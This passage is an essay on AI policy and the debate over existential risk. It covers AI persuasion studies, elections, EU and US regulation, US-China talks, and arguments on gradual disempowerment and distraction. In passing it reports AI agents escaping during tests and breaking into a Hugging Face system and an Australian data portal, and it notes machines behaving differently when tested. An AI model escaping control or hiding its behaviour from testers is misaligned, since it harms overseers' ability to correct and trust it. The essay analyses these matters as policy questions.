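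In another experiment, 18 professional fundraisers competed with Claude to persuade people to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude by 21.3 pence.

These are large effects from a carefully designed study, but they fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, whereas most voters would close such a chat. The human debaters couldn't paste in prepared text, which put them at some disadvantage against an AI that types 294 words in under a second.

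Similar experiments have used real candidates. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises work by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI persuaded voters mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points.

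### Elections so far

There is little sign that AI has decided an election. The Alan Turing Institute found 27 AI-generated falsehoods that spread widely during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and no evidence that they changed a result. Meta said that less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections was AI content. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 political uses of AI from the same year and found that half weren't meant to deceive. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

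The usual counterexample is Slovakia, where a fake recording of a party leader discussing vote-buying circulated two days before the 2023 election. His party lost by about five points, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss.

The evidence from 2024 is mostly about fakes, however, and conversations work differently. Researchers can count viral videos because they are public, but private chats leave no public trace. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, so the reassuring results of 2024 may not apply to later elections.

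A rough calculation shows how far such conversations might matter. If a share r of voters has one, and a net share d of those people switches from one candidate to the other and stays switched until polling day, the margin between the candidates changes by

2 × r × d.

If r = 2% and d = 5%, which are invented values, the result is 0.2 percentage points. A difference that small would go unnoticed in most elections, but Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about that much. Reach matters as much as persuasive skill, and a campaign still has to get people to reply.

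All six models in the Hackenburg experiments came from four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to the paper, such companies could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to their models, because they decide which positions the models argue for.

### What Brussels can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $40 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

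The Commission has been slow to use these powers against the leading laboratories. In October, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission has "only sent requests for information", although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the requests an investigation. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

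Any case would raise the question of whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. One official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply while a model is in testing, but do apply if it escapes and affects the European market. If the courts disagree, the Commission will have little power over a dangerous model until its maker decides to sell it.

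The parts of the Act closest to the Dutch scandal aren't in force yet. They impose duties such as human oversight and record-keeping on "high-risk" systems, including those that help authorities grant or reclaim benefits. Most of these duties were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Act also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so a European MiDAS might escape these duties altogether. (European data-protection law does restrict fully automated decisions, whatever the technology.)

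The amending law also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which even a narrow image tool can do. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use such systems in the EU. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### What Washington asks for

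The American government has mostly asked for promises. On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the title doesn't indicate how capable the systems are. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of oversight: each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an outside auditor, and sets up an independent board committee to see that problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

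The AI accord now has deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in early December to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The public will at least be able to see whether a company misses a deadline.

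The auditor is the most valuable of the four layers, but the company will choose and pay it. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, although the law imposes duties and penalties on them that the accord lacks. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports the argument that Washington will rely on the companies' own assurances until it can assess advanced systems independently.

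The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies under existing consumer law and is expected to compel documents and testimony. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June for the government to examine leading models before release. Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

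A government can build its own expertise, as Britain has. Its AI Security Institute helped run and pay for the persuasion experiments, and its simulations of GPT-6 Astra revealed a problem that OpenAI's own test had missed. But the institute can examine an unreleased model only if the company gives it access.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. OpenAI can afford a costly audit more easily than a start-up can, though rules can exempt small developers, as California's largely do.

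### A hotline to Beijing

In September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the first meeting would take place by November. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

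The Chinese version was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". Bessent's wording covered "major" military actions, which leaves room for argument about minor ones. Narrow AI is enough to make this a current issue, since a weapon can recognise and attack a tank without broader abilities such as conversation.

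Competition continued alongside the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres in other countries. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

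The incident channel is a more modest idea and probably a more useful one. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the same article, asks what would happen if American AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure, much as OpenAI's got into an Australian government data portal. Washington would need to convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor also quoted there, notes that much depends on how the text defines an "incident" and on who answers at each end.

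The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline in 1963 to talk about missiles they owned and commanded. An AI company owns its agents and the records of what they did. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI for access to those records. An American official using the new line to Beijing would have to ask the company what had happened before explaining it.

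## How does present disruption bear on the case for concern?

People who worry about strong AI often mention what existing systems are doing to work, the economy and government, as if the connection were obvious. Strong AI caused none of that disruption, so the connection needs an argument. Supporters of the case for concern treat present disruption as evidence that strong AI is near, as proof that AI can do great harm, as the early stage of a later catastrophe, or as practice for governing stronger systems. Many critics argue instead that worrying about hypothetical systems takes time and attention away from people whom existing systems are hurting. A reader can accept any one of these five arguments and reject the others.

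### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The simplest argument from present disruption assumes that a single path leads from current AI to strong AI. It holds that because strong AI would replace nearly all mental work, and AI is already replacing some of it, we must be part of the way there. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this assumption the first-step fallacy in the 1960s, and Stuart Dreyfus compared it to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon. The monkey gains height, and would gain more in a taller tree, but the tallest trees are little more than 100 metres high, and being good at climbing them doesn't help the monkey get any higher than that.

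Job losses are an especially poor measure of progress, because a machine can wipe out an occupation by doing one thing cheaply. In the 1920s, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Mechanical switches eliminated most of those jobs over the following decades without bringing anyone closer to a machine that could do every mental task.

Dreyfus's comparison doesn't prove that today's AI is like climbing a tree to reach the moon. A rocket 100 kilometres up is also nowhere near the moon, but its builders have a method that works for the rest of the journey. Which case we are in depends on whether the same method keeps producing new abilities in new fields. Tests of the models help to answer that question, while payroll records are hardly any help.

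Bayes' rule shows how much job losses can add to the case for concern. Let "near" mean that strong AI will arrive within ten years, and "ordinary" mean that AI will remain a technology like electricity over that time, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. When the job market changes, we multiply the odds of "near" against "ordinary" by the probability of that change if strong AI is near, divided by its probability if AI is ordinary.

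Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance of "near". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Observation | Chance if near | Chance if ordinary | The 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms hire fewer young people into exposed jobs | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| AI takes over whole occupations in many unrelated fields, with nobody checking its work | 30% | 3% | 53% |
| There is no mass unemployment yet | 80% | 97% | 8% |

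The fall in junior hiring barely strengthens the case for concern, because good office software or remote work could also cause it. If AI took over many unrelated occupations, that would be much stronger evidence, but this hasn't happened. Sceptics can't take much comfort from a calm job market, though, since firms adopt technology slowly and employment could look normal until shortly before strong AI arrived.

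Someone who has already raised their estimate because of what models can do in tests should be careful about raising it again when those abilities lead to job losses, because they would be counting much of the same evidence twice. The job losses mainly add information about how fast firms adopt AI.

A better reason to think present disruption means strong AI is near is that commercial success could help bring it about. Companies that earn money from today's models, or persuade investors that they soon will, can pay for larger computers and more researchers. This makes strong AI more likely if the obstacle is money. If the obstacle is a missing idea, the extra spending pays for more attempts to find one but doesn't guarantee success.

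### Harm that needs no strong AI

Michigan's fraud software and the Dutch risk model both helped to impoverish innocent families, and neither was remotely close to strong AI. These cases show that AI can do great harm without being strong, so they justify concern about AI and, in Michigan's case, about ordinary software. They are a much weaker reason for concern about strong AI, though the two conclusions are easy to confuse because both contain the word "AI".

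The lives AI has already wrecked don't show that strong AI would wreck lives on a larger scale, though people often argue this on the grounds that strong AI would be a more powerful version of the same thing. Michigan's system did harm because it was bad at its job, and a more capable system would probably have accused fewer innocent people. The argument about losing control concerns a different problem, a machine that is extremely good at pursuing the wrong goal, and extra ability makes that problem worse.

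In both scandals, officials gave a system authority without checking its results, and outsiders needed years to find out. This is some evidence for premise 4, that preparation takes time, because the same kinds of institution would have to deal with strong AI.

Campaigners have a practical reason to blur the distinction between present disruption and loss of control. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, and that people became more concerned when the subject was lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. A campaign can honestly mention several dangers, but a voter who supports regulation because she fears for her job hasn't accepted that a machine might escape control, and a law that paid for her retraining would do nothing to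 prevent that.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. A commentator in ITWeb writes that AI "needs no ambitions of its own to cause major harm" and blames recent incidents with AI agents on excessive permissions, exposed passwords and poor supervision. A sceptic may infer that people should correct such carelessness and can leave strong AI alone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this reasoning as the "Argument from Human Frailty", which starts from the claim that AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people fail in some way. The argument adds that people already have good reasons to correct their failings, and concludes that they hardly need to spend money studying a machine takeover.

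Swoboda and colleagues answer that we can trace any accident to a human failing by following the decisions back far enough. The starting claim is therefore true but useless, because it doesn't identify which failings to correct. Finding that out may require studying how a takeover could happen. For example, OpenAI's staff ignored the alert before the Hugging Face break-in. That was a human failing, but to recognise how serious the alert was, they would have had to know what a large group of cooperating agents might do.

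### Risk factors and accumulated damage

Present disruption might also matter because it leads to something worse. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which may not be able to destroy humanity's prospects by itself but makes such a catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

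If F is a risk factor such as war, then

P(catastrophe) = P(F) × P(catastrophe | F) + P(no F) × P(catastrophe | no F).

Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe this century is 5% with a great-power war and 1% without one, and that rivalry over AI raises the chance of war from 10% to 15%. The chance of catastrophe then rises from 1.4% to 1.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could add to existential risk even if no machine is intelligent enough to be a threat itself.

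Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several such routes. Governments that believe they are in an AI race may cooperate less, neglect safety and invest in autonomous weapons. Governments may also lose power to technology companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. And AI surveillance gives states more power over their own citizens.

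All these routes are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate the size of any of the effects. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. If AI helped doctors contain a pandemic, it could easily reduce the total by more than the 0.2 points in the example. Counting only harmful effects would make almost any major technology an existential risk factor, including railways, which let the great powers of 1914 mobilise millions of men on fixed timetables.

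Someone who thinks strong AI is impossible could accept every step of the argument about risk factors. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about AI and existential risk even if the first two premises of the case are false, but it can't support those premises.

Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a related argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, of one overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, add up until they pass a critical threshold. In her example, as Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, manipulation, weaker digital and biological security, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations slowly converge until a shock brings down a society that could once have withstood it.

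Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair them. Suppose AI does one unit of damage to a society's institutions every year, and courts, journalists and elections repair 10% of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at 10 units, where yearly repair equals yearly damage, so a society that would collapse at 15 units is safe. But if AI also weakens the courts and the press, and they repair only 5% a year, the damage rises from 10 units toward 20 and passes 15 after about 14 years.

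Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore requires AI to weaken the means of repair as well as cause harm. In Michigan and the Netherlands, lawyers, journalists and politicians exposed the damage, though slowly and after the victims had suffered greatly. Jedlička notes that Kasirzadeh compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. When the physiologist Friedrich Goltz tried something like this in 1869, healthy frogs struggled to get out at about 25°C, and only the frogs whose brains he had removed stayed in the water.

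### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how disruption could turn into catastrophe. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any machine plotting to take it. The process would run roughly as follows.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work.
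2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that work. Companies and governments that insist on keeping people lose ground to rivals that don't.
3. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so businesses pay less attention to what they want. Governments live off taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on workers, and have less reason to keep workers healthy, educated or content.
4. The organisations that gain from this use their wealth to influence laws and opinion in favour of more automation. Each system then weakens the checks that people might have used to correct the others.
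5. People can no longer command resources or change what happens. In the worst case, machines outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that in the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and about 60% of national income goes to labour. People are so central to both supply and demand that it is hard to picture an economy without them. Their best real-world comparison for the third step is the oil state. A government funded by oil needs little from its citizens and often listens to them less. Norway is an important exception. It was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue.

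Wiener and Bostrom worried about a machine with the wrong goal, but this argument applies even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Competition among the owners could still lead to a result that hardly any of them wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning individual systems won't be enough, and they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

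How quickly firms that drop human oversight catch up with cautious ones depends on how large an advantage automation gives them. If 10% of an industry automates and grows by 6% a year while the cautious 90% grows by 3%, the automated firms need about 77 years to catch up, which leaves plenty of time to notice and pass laws. If they grow by 23% a year instead, they need about 12 years. In software, human bottlenecks have meant that far more code has led to only modestly more finished products, which suggests that the advantage is still small there.

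The later steps of gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, require strong AI or something close to it. They offer an alternative to a sudden takeover and don't assume a sudden jump in ability, but their argument depends on machines eventually replacing people across nearly all mental work. Present disruption is the beginning of this process only if AI keeps improving that far. Their argument supports premise 3, that the effects could be very bad, but doesn't help settle whether strong AI will arrive.

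Some of what they predict for the early stages resembles recent events. They expect firms to stop investing in people's skills before machines can fully replace those people, because the firms anticipate the replacement. The fall in junior hiring could be an example, though it may have other causes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots in practice, proposes another intermediate stage, in which people compete with colleagues who work with AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those colleagues let the AI's judgment replace their own and still outperform everyone else, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values even though people were nominally doing it.

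One objection is that somebody owns the machines. If AI does what its owners want, income that used to go to workers goes to shareholders, who are still human and still in charge. That might be terribly unequal, but it wouldn't disempower humanity as a whole. A defender can reply that ownership depends on the state enforcing it, and that people can keep formal control after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, for example, though he has no say in setting them. But British kings lost their power in ways people could easily notice, as when Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649.

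Jedlička also appeals to resistance when he objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He says the people in them barely interpret what is happening to them, organise or fight back, although people have done so throughout the history of technology. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that the pressures in one part of society undermine resistance in another. That may be true, but they would have to show that these pressures are usually stronger than the resistance.

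Jedlička still expects serious social conflict, and thinks much of it could come from the belief that very powerful AI is on its way. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. A company that stops training young staff because it expects machines to replace them behaves similarly. If he is right, expecting strong AI could do great damage even if it never arrived, and a violent conflict over it would be a risk factor in Ord's sense.

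### Practising on weaker systems

A more hopeful argument is that societies can use today's AI to learn how to govern stronger AI. Whether they can depends on how much the two problems have in common, and the usual labels hide this. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers who divided their field into "near-term" and "long-term" issues were mixing up four dimensions:

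- **capabilities**, or how advanced the AI system is;
- **impacts**, or how far into the future its effects reach;
- **certainty**, or how well people understand the problem;
- **extremity**, or how large the effects could be.

Present capabilities can have distant impacts. It is uncertain, for example, whether today's hiring software will entrench inequality for generations. A researcher who thinks only in terms of "near" and "long" may overlook this question, and Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that the whole field was neglecting others like it. The labels also cause people to misread one another. Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey about when superintelligence would arrive, which is a matter of capabilities, but Bostrom's case rested on how extreme the impacts could be.

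Each dimension is also a matter of degree, so governing AI now is not sharply separate from governing it later. A duty to report incidents, for example, would serve both purposes. The law could require anyone who runs an important automated system to keep records of what it does, and to report serious failures promptly to an outside body with the power to read those records. In Michigan, such a body could have seen within months that appeals were overturning most of the fraud findings. After the Hugging Face break-in, it could have examined the agents' messages without depending on OpenAI for access. American aviation has had something similar since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others.

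People who disagree about strong AI can still agree on the need for oversight. The ITWeb commentator, who is sceptical of superintelligence, wants incident reporting, independent testing and consequences for preventable failures. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes common ground between researchers who focus on present injustice and those who focus on losing control of AI. Both groups distrust technology companies to regulate themselves, want strong oversight, and worry that design flaws built in today will be harder to reverse later.

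Not every safeguard helps with both present harms and existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing bias from training data could make a present system fairer but might do nothing about existential risk. Some of the experience gained with weak systems may not transfer either. Michigan could refund people and learn from its mistakes, but a society can't learn from a disaster it doesn't survive. Weak systems also don't usually hide what they are doing, so an inspector who has spent ten years examining benefit software will have legal powers, staff and good habits, but little practice with a machine that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

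### A rival for attention

Critics of the case also argue from present disruption. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, fuels a race between nations and weakens the case for regulation. They added that it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion and excludes people who understand other kinds of harm.

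Critics can make this argument without claiming that strong AI is impossible, and it is strongest when it concerns institutions. Legislatures have limited time, research councils have fixed budgets, and ministers can meet only so many experts. Any time or money they give to people who study an imagined machine leaves less for people who study benefit fraud software, even if nobody intends that. ITWeb's commentator warns that an agenda built around superintelligence could divert attention from insecure products, surveillance, concentrated power and the electricity and water that data centres use. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

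In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) replied to *Nature* with a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. Price thinks that setting aside a danger to the whole species requires far more certainty than the editors of *Nature* could have had.

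Price is right about when to take a danger seriously, but dividing a budget also requires knowing what additional money would achieve. Suppose £10 million could either save 1,000 families from false accusations or reduce the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, the reduction in risk would save eight lives on average, not counting future generations. Reasonable people could choose either, and in practice nobody can measure such a small reduction. Price wants the same institutions to work on both kinds of risk, since a sensible regulator would have to deal with both anyway.

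Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, depending on their group, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

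The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could be chance. Participants in the third experiment, whatever they had read, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and about equally serious.

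One result went the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those tests would come out positive by chance even if none of the hypotheses were true. After they adjusted for this, the result just missed statistical significance. In the third experiment, which was larger, the rating was 0.11 points higher among people who had read about existential risk. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error around that difference at about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely.

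This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes individuals stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about public debate over several years, because participants saw a few headlines once. They could also give both dangers high ratings without choosing between them, whereas a parliamentary committee has to divide its time.

Swoboda and colleagues looked at institutions more directly by breaking the distraction argument into its parts. Critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI instead of present AI. For each of these four effects, the researchers asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

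They found little support for most of this. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to about $25 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply and could also explain why people began to worry. Executives are prominent in debates about AI, but tobacco and energy executives also had power over policy, and they usually used it to play risks down. Politicians haven't ignored present harms. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

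Swoboda and colleagues make a strong case that critics have mostly asserted, rather than shown, that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. But one of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Their examples of laws about present harms show that politicians still had some time for the subject, but not how much they would have had if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some distraction, and that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, though they think this is natural for an international meeting.

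Research money raises the same difficulty. In November 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Talk of existential risk evidently hadn't stopped them from funding this work, and may even have helped by making AI fashionable, though they might have given more without it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open. To answer them, researchers would need to compare similar committees or funding bodies that differed in how much they heard about existential risk, and count hours, grants and invited experts.

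Even a clear shift in attention away from present harms could have causes other than fear of strong AI. The European Union has gained powers over general-purpose models while postponing duties that might protect people from another Dutch childcare scandal, which looks like the distraction that critics describe. But the EU presented the postponement mainly as a way to simplify the rules and give companies time while technical standards were unfinished. Those protections seem to have been delayed because of the cost of compliance.
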